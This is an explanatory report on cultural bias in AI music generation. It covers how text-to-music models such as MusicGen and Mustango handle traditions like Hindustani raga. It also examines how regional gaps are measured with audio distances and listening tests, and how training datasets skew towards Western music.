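# Reducing cultural bias in AI music generation: changes to training data, models and interfaces, and what each costs

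## How music generators work and where cultural bias enters

A text-to-music model turns a written description, sometimes with lyrics or reference audio, into recorded sound. These models reproduce some musical traditions well and others badly. Cultural misrepresentation here means omitting a tradition, rendering it wrongly, pulling it towards mainstream styles or reducing it to a stereotype. According to *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026), the training data for audio generators still leans towards Western music, and the generators do worse on underrepresented traditions. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) assembled a large set of generated music from around the world to look for such gaps between regions.

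The proposed interventions change the training data, the model or the interface through which people use it. Which biases each one can correct depends on how a generator turns words into sound.

### From a request to a recording

Suppose a user asks for Hindustani music, the classical music of northern India, in the melodic framework raga Bhairavi and the 16-beat rhythmic cycle teental. A text encoder first converts the request into numbers. A generator then uses those numbers to build a compressed description of some audio, and an audio decoder expands that description into a playable waveform.

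The text encoder is usually a language model trained only on text. It splits the request into words and pieces of words and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how that piece is used in writing. The embedding for "Bhairavi" is therefore based on how people use the word in writing, not on recordings of the music. The generator learns to connect embeddings to sound when developers train it on recordings paired with captions. It can learn what Bhairavi recordings have in common if many captions mention the name, but if none do, it receives an embedding that it hasn't learned to connect to a melody.

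The generator still produces audio when a prompt contains an unfamiliar word, because nothing in the basic design stops it. In a common technique called classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, *c* with the prompt and *u* without it. *Noise2Music* (Huang, Park et al., 2023), which describes a Google system, gives the final prediction as *u* + *w*(*c* − *u*), with *w* greater than 1. At *w* = 3, a common setting, the formula triples the difference the prompt makes. A word with no learned link to sound adds nothing to that difference, so guidance cannot strengthen its effect. The familiar words in the prompt still steer the result, and the general statistics of the training data determine the rest.

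### Two research models and the commercial field

Most tests of remedies for cultural bias have used two open models from 2023, MusicGen and Mustango. Both are now old, and they work quite differently.

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduces MusicGen, a Meta model that generates music much as a chatbot generates text. A compression program called EnCodec divides audio into 50 frames per second and describes each frame with four codes, or tokens, each from a learned list of 2,048. The first code gives a coarse approximation, and each further code corrects the error left by the codes before it. A text encoder named T5 converts the prompt into embeddings, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses them to predict the codes step by step. Thirty seconds of music require 6,000 codes, which MusicGen predicts in 1,500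 steps by staggering the four streams so that the network works on all of them at once. At each step, it keeps the 250 most likely candidates for a code and draws one of them at random. The codes for a melodic turn that was rare in training can fall outside those 250, in which case MusicGen can't generate it.

*Mustango* (Melechovsky, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise in a compressed representation of audio and removes a little of it in each of 200 steps, guided by a text caption, a list of beats and a list of chords. When the user supplies no beats or chords, two other networks predict them from the caption. The beat predictor predicts a count between 1 and 4, and the chord predictor produces a timed sequence of chords, such as A minor, then E.

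The requested teental cycle has sixteen beats, which is not one of the available counts. Mustango's clips also last at most ten seconds, so a single cycle fits only at 96 beats per minute or faster, and much Hindustani music is slower. The chord predictor also proposes a harmonic progression, though Hindustani music sets melody against a drone. Melechovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the model's controls are limited to Western music, since chords and keys may be missing or take another form in, for instance, Indian or Chinese classical music.

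Commercial systems are now well ahead of both. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranks Suno v6, released in September 2026, first among models for vocal music, with an Elo rating of 1144. The smaller v6-mini follows at 1132, then Mureka V9.5 at 1102. Google's Lyria 3.5 is rated 1051 and Eleven Music v2.5 is rated 1016. Elo ratings are computed from pairwise comparisons, in which evaluators hear two tracks made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which. On the usual formula, the gap between Suno v6 and Lyria 3.5 means that listeners would prefer the Suno track in about 63 of 100 pairings. These votes measure preference, and a listener who has never heard the raga Bhairavi may well prefer a track that renders it incorrectly.

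Outsiders know much less about how these products work. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), which also covers later versions, describes a diffusion model trained on audio with text captions at several levels of detail. It mentions tests on genres, moods and instruments but gives no breakdown by region or tradition. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), promises polished music "across every genre and style" but gives no figures for any particular tradition. It is unclear whether findings on MusicGen and Mustango apply to these products.

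### What a wrong rendering would be

A raga is a melodic framework that determines which notes a performer uses, the weight of each note, the ways of moving between them and the characteristic phrases. Bhairavi in its basic form uses the flattened second, third, sixth and seventh degrees of the scale. A pianist can play exactly those notes and still not play Bhairavi, because much of a raga lies in the movement between notes. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025), in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, name some of the ornaments a model has to capture: the meend, a glide from one note to another; the gamaka, an embellishment on a note or between two notes; and the murki, a quick ornamental turn.

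A tala is a rhythmic cycle. The tala called teental has 16 beats in four groups of four, and performers aim their phrases to land on the first beat. Four bars of an ordinary pop song also add up to 16 beats, so a generator can get the count right by accident without marking the start of the cycle in the melody or the drumming.

Turkish art music has a comparable pair, the makam and the usul. A makam is a melodic mode whose intervals can fall between the notes of a piano, and an usul is a rhythmic cycle that musicians learn as a sequence of drum strokes. Rounding the intervals to the nearest semitone gives a wrong makam, even if every instrument in the recording is Turkish. The labelled archive that Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury used holds 200 Hindustani ragas and 26 talas, along with 100 Turkish makams and 62 usuls. A tag such as "Indian classical" doesn't identify which of the 200 ragas a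 recording contains.

### Where bias enters

Cultural bias can enter through the choice of recordings, before anyone designs a model. Meta trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of licensed music: 10,000 tracks from an internal collection, 25,000 from the stock library Shutterstock and 365,000 from the stock library Pond5. Stock libraries supplied more than 97% of the tracks. All of the stock tracks are instrumental, which excludes the singing central to Hindustani music. Copet and colleagues say that the data contain a larger proportion of Western-style music, and surveys of dataset hours find a similar skew across the field. Suno trained v6 on catalogue licensed from Warner and BMG, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Licensing helps with permission but does not remove the bias, because coverage then depends on what the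 partners own and agree to license.

A model can learn to connect the word "Bhairavi" with the music only if the word is attached to a recording of it. Huang and colleagues needed captions for about 340,000 hours of music, far more than people could write. They gave a language model the titles and artists of 150,000 popular songs and had it write some four million sentences describing them. A second network, which places text and audio in a shared embedding space, then compared each clip with all the sentences and chose the closest. They supplemented these captions with song titles, genre and instrument tags, and short phrases written by human raters. A title might name the raga. Otherwise, an unlabelled Bhairavi recording could receive only the nearest phrase from a vocabulary based largely on popular songs, perhaps something about a calm mood and a plucked string instrument.

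The format in which a system stores music also limits what it can represent. MIDI, the standard way of encoding notes for computers, assumes Western pitch and rhythm by default. MusicGen and Mustango generate audio, so those assumptions don't constrain them directly. EnCodec has no grid of semitones, and at 50 frames per second a glide can stretch over many frames. It may still reproduce a sarangi, the bowed fiddle of Hindustani music, less faithfully than a guitar if its codes came mostly from Western recordings, though that is a conjecture. The optional inputs are more restrictive. MusicGen accepts a reference melody, but it first reduces the audio to a chromagram, a chart of how strongly each of the twelve pitch classes sounds, and keeps only the strongest at each moment. Copet and colleagues chose an analysis window of about half a second to hide fine temporal detail, so that the model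 would not simply copy the original. A window that long loses a quick murki, and the chromagram rounds a makam interval between two semitones to one or the other.

The text encoder adds a language barrier. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste–sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) played MusicGen clips to listeners in Argentina, Italy and Japan, but wrote every prompt in English because the model's T5 encoder uses English. Names from other languages can also be spelled several ways (teental, teentaal, tintal), and these spellings split into different tokens and may not get similar embeddings.

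Bias can also enter through the interface. *Towards Responsible AI Music* (de Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a music model from the generative system around it, which includes the interface and the logic that hides some of the model's settings. A model may therefore have an ability that no button or suggested prompt brings out. Menus of moods are a doubtful substitute for the names of traditions, because listeners in different countries may describe the same music differently. Spanio and colleagues generated clips from taste words and asked 361 participants to label them. Participants in Italy and Japan mostly labelled the rough, dissonant clips sour, while those in Argentina mostly labelled them bitter. Correcting for participants' habits in using rating scales removed much of the overall difference between countries, but differences in how they matched sounds with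 words remained.

Some musicians trace the bias to an earlier stage, when developers decide what to build. *The Moving Drone* (2026), which grew out of its first author's practice of Hindustani music, finds Eurocentric bias in how tasks are defined as well as in datasets and model architectures. It also questions the priority that standard benchmarks give to high fidelity and realism. A developer who optimises for those qualities can improve every score without correcting the model's mistakes in a raga.

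### Four kinds of failure

The request for Bhairavi can go wrong in four ways, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

Absence means that the model has no usable connection between the request and any music. One can test for this by replacing "Bhairavi" with the name of another raga. If the output does not change systematically, the name has no effect. Poor rendering means that the model produces the right kind of music but makes mistakes in it. For example, the output may be recognisable Hindustani music but use the natural third where Bhairavi needs the flattened one, or lose the rhythmic cycle after a few rounds.

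When a model drifts, its output moves towards styles that dominate the training data, for example by putting a sitar melody over a drum kit and a chord progression. The best evidence on drift comes from a study of generators in general. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 prompts with each of five strategies, from an empty prompt to sentences with grammar modelled on real captions. It ran them through MusicGen and two newer models, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, and compared the results with 10,000 tracks by human musicians. The models repeatedly produced certain tempi and standard band line-ups and failed to produce silences, and the choice of model affected the output more than the style of prompting did. The study did not sort its music by tradition, so it shows a pull towards each model's defaults but not how much of any tradition is lost.

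If every request for Indian music returns sitar, tabla and a meditative mood, the generator is stereotyping, even if each track is accurate. Stereotyping is the hardest of the four to notice because it shows only across many outputs. It may also be the easiest to make worse, since a developer who adds a thousand similar sitar recordings tagged "Indian" reduces the absence of Indian music from the training data but strengthens the stereotype.

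### The proposal in *Who Gets Heard?*

*Who Gets Heard?*, a short paper by Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (November 2025), offers the broadest plan for reducing cultural bias in AI music generation. They trace misrepresentation to four design choices: catch-all labels such as "world" or "ethnic", training data without regional or cultural details, symbolic formats with Western defaults, and prompt interfaces that steer users with English tags such as "cinematic" or "relaxing". They argue that remedies are needed at several levels because the causes lie at several levels.

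The recommendations for datasets are to document each recording's origin, performers, instruments and permissions, audit how much each genre contributes, and obtain communities' consent where recordings are sensitive or sacred. Models should let users trace which data influenced an output, and training should give more weight to underrepresented styles. Interfaces should display genre and region controls prominently and use specific names, such as Gnawa or Taiko, with some explanation of the style. Recommendations for governance include giving musicians a role in design, letting creators opt out, and providing payment where appropriate.

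The paper lists possible interventions but contains no evidence that any of them works. Mehta and colleagues based their recommendations on argument and on unstructured interviews with researchers, practitioners and professionals in music and AI, and did not test any of them. Some of the recommendations could also conflict. Consent requirements and opt-outs may shrink the collections that reweighting needs, and a prominent button for a region could encourage stereotypes if it draws on a narrow range of music. The paper leaves the question of how to achieve cultural fidelity without stereotypes to future research.

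Mehta and colleagues consider it "practically and epistemologically impossible" for an AI system to represent all the world's music equally, because genres are fluid and hybrid and new ones keep appearing. This leaves open what a fair goal would be. Representing traditions in proportion to their population or audience would still require someone to decide where one tradition ends and the next begins, and using audience size would also favor music that is already popular.

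A more workable standard is to judge how the model handles requests. When someone asks for Bhairavi in teental, musicians trained in the tradition should be able to accept the result as a competent attempt. If the model can't manage that, the interface should display a notice instead of presenting a substitute as what the user requested. This standard sets a minimum quality for each tradition without requiring equal quality across them. Developers can test it one tradition at a time, without a census of the world's music. The tests need judges, who will not always agree; in lighter Hindustani forms, for example, performers use notes outside Bhairavi's basic seven. Where a community refuses to have its recordings used, the fair result is for the model to leave out its music.

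The standard gives no guidance for the many prompts that name no tradition, such as "relaxing evening music". The generator must still produce music in some style. Visible region controls let users make that choice, but the developer still sets the default for those who don't use them.

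## How cultural bias and its reduction are measured

Researchers measure cultural bias in generated music either by computing the distance between a model's output and real recordings or by running listening tests. Computing distances is practical for thousands of tracks from dozens of countries, but it depends on neural networks that have cultural biases of their own. Listening tests avoid those networks, but their results depend on who the listeners are.

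### Distance from real recordings

The usual measure is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). A trained network turns every recording into an embedding, both for the generated tracks and for a reference set of real ones. FAD then compares the two sets:

FAD = ‖*m* − *m′*‖² + tr(*S* + *S′* − 2√(*SS′*))

Here *m* and *m′* are the mean embeddings of the real and the generated music. *S* and *S′* are the covariance matrices of those embeddings, which describe how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero.

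If the embedding is a single number, FAD is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if real Hindustani recordings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a model's imitations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, FAD is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 0.5)² = 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The model's lack of variety contributes 2.25 of this, which would remain even if a developer corrected the mean. FAD can therefore register stereotyping as well as error, but the single score doesn't separate them.

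*Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) points out that the formula for Frechet Audio Distance (FAD) relies on several assumptions, including that the embeddings roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and half of the real recordings belong to a style at 3 and half to a style at 7. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2. A generator whose output forms a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FAD of zero, yet about two-thirds of its tracks fall between the two styles, where there are no real recordings.

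In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Kernel Audio Distance to avoid this assumption. A kernel function gives each pair of recordings a similarity, close to 1 if their embeddings nearly coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. KAD is the average similarity among the generated tracks, plus the average among the real ones, minus twice the average between generated and real. The blurred tracks in the example resemble each other more than they resemble either real style, so KAD would be above zero. *SsgCaps* (2026) sets the width of the kernel to the median distance between recordings in the reference set, so what counts as "close" depends on how varied the real music is, and scores for two traditions are not on quite the same scale.

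KAD also suits small collections better than FAD. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, explain that FAD tends to be too high when estimated from few tracks. A generator could look worse at a sparsely recorded tradition for that reason alone. KAD doesn't have this tendency, though it is still noisy when the sample is small.

Neither measure closely matches listeners' judgments. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed FAD to evaluate algorithms that clean up damaged music. Its correlation with human ratings of distorted recordings was 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the best of the older measures. For generated music, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026), in *MuQ-Eval*, cite a rank correlation of only 0.14 between listeners' preferences and FAD computed with a common network, VGGish. This means FAD puts about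 57 of every 100 pairs in the same order as listeners do, compared with 50 by guessing. FAD scores also conflicted with listeners' judgments in the experiments on adapting MusicGen and Mustango to single traditions.

KAD does not always improve on FAD. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) compares the two on a benchmark of sound effects, using two embedding networks. Within sound categories, KAD's correlations with quality ratings were 0.37 and 0.39, while FAD's were 0.54 and 0.45.

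### Votes and Elo ratings

The usual formula for Elo ratings converts the gap between two models into an expected share of pairwise votes. If model A leads model B by *d* points, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the comparisons.

Because the rating pools all prompts, it can hide poor performance in one tradition. Suppose A wins only 20% of comparisons on requests for Hindustani music, which make up 5% of the prompts, and 70% on all other prompts. Its overall share is 67.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 127 points. If it also won 70% of the Hindustani comparisons, its lead would be 147 points, only 20 points higher. A leaderboard could publish separate ratings by tradition, but each rating would need enough votes from people who know the music.

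### Four commercial models and 79 countries

The main evidence on regional differences is GlobalDISCO, a dataset that Solak, Grötschla and colleagues introduced in *Bias beyond Borders* in October 2025. They began with 148,000 artist profiles from MusicBrainz, an open music database, and added biographies from Wikipedia. To balance the sample, they limited each country to 374 artists. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a style description and lyrics for each artist. For one Turkish band, the description listed Turkish folk, Sufi music, arabesque, Anatolian rock and pop/rock, and briefly described the vocals and themes.

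Four commercial models (Suno v4, Udio v1.5 Allegro, Mureka v6 and Riffusion FUZZ 0.8) generated 73,792 tracks from these prompts, based on about 9,300 artists from 79 countries and with lyrics in 147 languages. Solak and colleagues compared these tracks with 92,859 real tracks by the same artists, using FAD and KAD with three embedding networks (PANNs, CLAP and MuQ-MuLan). The table gives KAD scores from one of these networks, averaged over the countries in each region.

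| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Southern Europe | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 9.3 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Northern Europe | 10.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 11.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| South-eastern Asia | 12.8 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
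| Western Asia | 14.1 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

All four models came closer to the real music of Northern America than to that of Africa or Southern Asia. Suno's score for Southern Asia was 2.3 times its score for Northern America, while Udio's was only 1.2 times. KAD has no natural unit, so a doubled score doesn't mean the music is twice as wrong. The amount of available music can't be the whole explanation, because Eastern Asia has a large recording industry and still scored badly. Eastern Asia was Riffusion's worst region with the other two networks.

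The choice of network changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the regions. In the table, Riffusion has a lower (better) score than Udio in 11 of the 13 regions. With the other networks, Udio did far better than Riffusion. In Western Europe, for example, Udio scored 2.2 and Riffusion 11.4 with one of these networks. The regional pattern is therefore more reliable than the model ranking, and these figures are not a sound basis for picking the best model.

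Genre mattered as well as geography. K-pop and southern hip hop scored almost as well as mainstream styles, but most regional genres, including soukous (a Central African dance music) and Australian pub rock, did significantly worse. For the six regional genres with the worst scores, Solak and colleagues measured whether the generated tracks were closer to real recordings of the genre or to real pop and rock. Mureka's output was closer to pop and rock for five of the six. Suno's opera and ghazals (a sung form of poetry) were closer to pop. This is direct evidence of drift in commercial products. Listeners also confirmed the drift in examples in the paper, but Solak and colleagues selected those tracks as clear cases, so they don't indicate how often it happens.

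Several features of the design limit the conclusions. Gemini wrote the style prompts, and if it wrote vaguer ones for artists with less detailed biographies, part of the gap comes from the prompts rather than the music models. The sample leaves out artists listed only under instrumental genres, which could exclude sitar or oud players. The reference tracks are up to ten of each artist's most viewed, so they favour hits. They also represent whole countries, whose artists include film singers and rock bands as well as classical musicians, so a poor score for Southern Asia is little evidence of how well the models generate ragas in particular.

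The smallest national samples are also small enough to inflate FAD, with 75 generated tracks, or fewer than 20 per model. KAD doesn't have this sample-size bias and shows a similar regional pattern, so small samples can't explain the whole pattern.

The models Solak and colleagues used to generate their tracks in 2025 are out of date. Suno has since gone from v4 to v6, and Mureka from v6 to V9.5. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on the 2026 versions. The regional gap may have narrowed as the models improved, or stayed the same while the sound became more polished.

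### Bias in the embeddings

FAD and KAD can reflect only differences that the embedding preserves. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, demonstrated this by altering recordings in known ways and recomputing FAD with six networks. In one group of tests, Jeong reversed the clips or cut them into pieces, some as short as a tenth of a second, and shuffled the pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, FAD's average response was 0.50 with the speech-recognition network Whisper and 0.04 with EnCodec, the compression network that MusicGen uses. Jeong used speech and environmental sounds, so the figures may not carry over to music. But if FAD with EnCodec is similarly insensitive to the order of events in music, a model could lose the tala with almost no effect on its score.

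GlobalDISCO has a related weakness. CLAP accepts ten seconds of audio at a time, so Solak and colleagues split each track into overlapping ten-second windows and averaged the embeddings. The average doesn't depend on the order of the windows, and a teental cycle at a moderate tempo doesn't fit in one window.

Networks pick up cultural bias from the recordings developers train them on. In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested five audio models on two collections of Western music and one each of Greek folk, Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic (southern Indian classical) music. They froze each model and trained a small classifier to predict tags from its embeddings. The score is how often the classifier ranks a recording that has a tag above one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. A version of CLAP trained only on music scored 80% on one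 Western collection, 69% on Hindustani music and 61% on Carnatic music. The strongest model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 97% on the other Western collection and 82% on Carnatic music.

These drops somewhat overstate the bias, since the collections have different tags and some sets may be harder. VGG-ish, a small network that the same three researchers had trained separately on each collection for an earlier study, also had its lowest score, 74%, on Carnatic music. In a second experiment, which allows a fairer comparison, Papaioannou and colleagues gave each model three examples per tag, including tags that were new to it, and compared the results with those of VGG-ish on the same task. After some fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio scored 57 out of 100 for accuracy on one Western collection, against 45 for VGG-ish. On Turkish makam it scored 54, against 56 for VGG-ish. Harder tags can't easily explain why Qwen2-Audio,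 with 8.4 billion parameters, had a large advantage on Western music and none on Turkish music.

Such a network can distort a measure of cultural bias in either direction. If it learned few distinctions within Carnatic music, it may place all Carnatic recordings close together, including those in the wrong raga, and the measured gap would be too small. But it may also separate unfamiliar music by features it has learned to distinguish, such as recording quality. A clean generated track would then lie far from a worn archive recording even if the melody were perfect, and the gap would be too large. GlobalDISCO used a different version of CLAP from the two that Papaioannou and colleagues tested, and its regional scores could contain both kinds of error.

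As a simple control, researchers could split the real recordings of each region into two halves by artist and measure the distance between the halves. If the two halves of the Carnatic recordings are as far apart as the generated tracks are from real Carnatic music, the score is not evidence against the generator. *Bias beyond Borders* reports no such baseline. Researchers could also recompute the scores with a network trained on more music from the tradition. *CultureMERT* (2025) describes further training of an embedding model on non-Western music. Training on Carnatic music also helped with Hindustani, Turkish and Greek recordings, so a tradition without a large archive might benefit from training on a neighbouring tradition's music.

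Replacing distances with an automatic judge doesn't remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues trained such a judge on expert ratings of clips from 31 music generators, and its ranking of the generators had a correlation of 0.957 with the experts' ranking. Heavily compressing the audio lowered the score in 97% of cases, but shifting the pitch of a whole clip lowered the score about as often as it raised it. That may be appropriate, since a raga remains the same raga when a singer starts from a different note. They didn't run the test that matters here, which would change one note of the scale. Other judges are more obviously biased. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that scorers trained on one collection of song ratings rely on genre as a proxy for quality and overrate pop. Using such a scorer as a training reward would push the model towards pop.

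Language models that accept audio could in principle answer specific questions about a track, such as which instrument is playing. *CMI-Bench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on such tasks and also found cultural bias, though a conference reviewer complained that this part of the paper lacked quantitative results.

### One set of clips in three countries

Human judgments also need careful interpretation, as the three-country study by Spanio and colleagues illustrates. The study is about associations between music and tastes rather than about authenticity, but it is a rare case in which listeners on three continents judged the same intervention. Participants (140 in Japan, 117 in Italy and 104 in Argentina) heard pairs of clips made from the same taste word, one by the original MusicGen and the other by a version fine-tuned to express tastes. They marked their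 preference on a slider from 0 to 10, on which 5 was neutral and higher values favoured the fine-tuned model.

The median was 5.6 in Argentina, 5.2 in Italy and 5.0 in Japan. The preference for the fine-tuned model was small but statistically reliable in Argentina and Italy, and absent in Japan. An earlier study had validated the model only in Italy, so a developer relying on that study would have had no warning that the improvement might not extend to Japan.

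In a second task, participants rated the fine-tuned clips from 1 to 5 on twelve words for tastes, emotions and temperature. Japanese ratings averaged 2.69, compared with about 1.98 in Argentina and Italy. But the groups used the scale differently. Japanese participants chose 1 or 5 for only 26% of their ratings, while Argentines and Italians did so for almost half. The higher Japanese average may therefore not mean that Japanese listeners heard more of nearly every quality.

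Spanio and colleagues therefore expressed each rating relative to the participant's own average and spread. A sourness rating of 4 from someone who usually gives 3 then counts the same as a 3 from someone who usually gives 2, provided that their ratings vary equally. The overall difference between countries vanished after this correction, but even a real difference would have vanished, because the method sets everyone's average to zero. A better reason to attribute the difference to rating habits is that Japanese participants gave higher ratings to pleasant and unpleasant emotions alike. The correction doesn't automatically remove differences in how participants from each country match sounds with words, so the modest differences that remained, such as the Argentine tendency to label rough clips bitter, are more informative.

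Listeners within each country also disagreed a great deal, with agreement between 0.10 and 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As a group, participants matched only 39 of the 100 clips to the taste in the prompt, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The groups also differed in age, averaging 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina, so some of the difference between countries may be unrelated to musical culture.

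### Testing an intervention

A test of cultural fidelity needs listeners trained in the tradition. Their preferences are useful, but asking them to identify what they hear is more informative. A model could generate 20 tracks for each of five ragas, and musicians who haven't seen the prompts could say which of the five each track is in. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. This method avoids rating scales and listeners' habits in using them. The test needs several ragas because a model that always produces Bhairavi would pass a test that asks only for Bhairavi. It should also include real recordings, to show how often the musicians agree about genuine performances.

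Expert panels are usually small, so their results are uncertain. If ten musicians each compare ten pairs and choose the adapted model in 60 of the 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and it is wider if each musician has consistent tastes. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend an analysis that accounts for both the raters and the items, with separate results for experts and lay listeners. They consider small studies worthwhile if they disclose their design and uncertainty. Listeners should hear the clips in random order, at matched loudness and without knowing which model made them. Researchers shouldn't pick the best outputs by hand.

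The clips need to be long. At 60 beats per minute, one cycle of teental takes 16 seconds, so a listener needs 48 seconds to hear three. Zhu and colleagues used ten-second clips, in which a listener can hear noise or a bad instrument sound but can't tell whether the melody keeps returning to the first beat. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, no accepted automatic measure can yet distinguish a coherent three-minute form from music that only sounds plausible from moment to moment.

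The same test should also cover what the intervention was not meant to change, including pop, neighbouring traditions and the variety of output within the target tradition, using the same prompts before and after. An average can hide a worse result in one category. In the taste study, Italian listeners preferred the fine-tuned MusicGen overall, mainly because of its sweet and sour clips, but they preferred the original for the word "salty".

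## Collecting, documenting and licensing recordings

A developer who wants a model to generate music in raga Bhairavi needs recordings of Bhairavi, labels that identify them and permission to use them. Researchers have mostly studied the supply of recordings, by counting the hours of music from each part of the world in existing datasets.

### Counting the hours

For *Music for All* (2025), Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues gathered about 5,000 papers by keyword search and kept roughly 800 from ten major conferences. Of these, 152 introduced a dataset, and together the datasets contain more than a million hours of music. The team labelled each dataset by hand with its regions and genres, and concluded that only 5.7% of the hours come from non-Western genres.

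The paper's regional table supports a narrower claim. Its nine regions add up to 10,373 hours, while the twelve genres in a companion table add up to about 1.07 million. The regional shares therefore appear to rest on about 1% of the music surveyed. The paper's "non-Western" category covers South Asia, the Middle East, Oceania, Central Asia, Latin America and Africa, which together have 576 hours, or 5.6% of the table. Unusually, it leaves out East Asia, which has 2,747 hours. Including East Asia would raise the non-Western share to 32%.

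*Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) also surveyed 152 dataset papers but put the share of the "Global South" at 14.6%. That term covers the same six regions, so the gap comes from differences in the hours.

| Region | Hours in *Music for All* | Hours in *Missing Melodies* |
|---|---|---|
| European | 6,128 | 6,128 |
| East Asian | 2,747 | 2,818 |
| American | 922 | 922 |
| Latin American | 323 | 333 |
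| South Asian | 89 | 589 |
| Central Asian | 57 | 57 |
| Oceanian | 42 | 42 |
| Middle Eastern | 38 | 570 |
| African | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 10,373 | 11,485 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from 500 more hours of South Asian music and 532 more of Middle Eastern music. These additions bring the six regions to 14.1% of the total, half a percentage point below the headline figure. The reason for the extra hours is unclear, but the unrounded totals for South Asia, the Middle East and East Asia each differ between the two tables by a whole number of hours, which suggests that one table includes a few complete collections that the other omits.

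The smaller table seems to omit at least one large collection. *Music for All* used Dunya, an archive of more than 1,300 hours from five traditions, for its own experiments. Dunya includes 405 hours of Turkish makam, yet the paper's regional table lists only 38 hours for the whole Middle East. If the table omits Dunya entirely, and if all of the archive belonged to the six regions, adding it would raise their share to about 16%.

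The figure is a poor basis for precise claims because one archive can almost triple it, but the direction of the skew is much more certain. Based on the population figures in *Missing Melodies*, there are about eight hours of music per million Europeans and 80 seconds per million Africans in both tables. Both surveys cover research datasets, so they don't show what commercial developers train on.

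### An entropy audit

In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta and colleagues suggest using entropy to audit how diverse a dataset is. Entropy measures how evenly the hours are spread over a set of categories. If *p* is the share of the hours in one category, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the categories. It is zero if one category holds everything, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of categories, if all have equal shares.

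In the *Music for All* table, Europe's share of the hours is 0.591, which contributes 0.45 bits of entropy. East Asia contributes 0.51 bits, the American category 0.31 and the other six regions 0.34 combined. The total is 1.61 bits, out of a maximum of 3.17 for nine regions. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equal regions. This is 3.05, so the hours are about as concentrated as if three regions had equal shares and the other six had none. The *Missing Melodies* table gives 1.94 bits, or 3.8 equal regions.

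Mehta and colleagues propose the measure for genres, but a genre audit would make the same datasets look more balanced than they are. The twelve genre totals in *Music for All* have an entropy of 3.17 bits out of a possible 3.58, the same as nine equally represented genres would have. Mehta and colleagues point out in *Missing Melodies* that most papers would file Kenyan folk music under "folk", so an even spread over genres can hide a very uneven spread over the world. An audit therefore needs both a genre label and a region label on each recording.

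Regional entropy also depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries. Splitting Europe into two equal regions would raise it by 0.59 bits without adding any recordings. Doubling the hours of African music would raise it only from 1.61 to 1.62 bits, because Africa's share is so small. A developer who optimised for entropy would therefore have little reason to collect the rarest music.

*Missing Melodies* draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of fairness to propose another criterion, which is to minimise the gap between the largest and smallest regional shares. In the *Music for All* table that gap is 58.8 percentage points, nearly all of it due to Europe. Deleting European recordings would shrink the gap without improving the model's performance on any other music. The criterion also assumes that a model's performance in a style is proportional to the hours of that style in its training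 data. There is reason to doubt this, because East Asia has the second-largest share in both tables, yet the commercial generators in *Bias beyond Borders* did poorly on its music. However, their training data may be quite different from the research datasets.

A minimum number of hours of labelled music for each tradition would be more useful than either summary. The developer would list the traditions the model is supposed to handle and report the hours for each. Another simple check is to count how often different instruments appear. According to *Missing Melodies*, guitar, piano or drums appear in 52% of the clips used to train VGGish, one of the networks used to compute the Fréchet Audio Distance, while sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appear in fewer than 3%.

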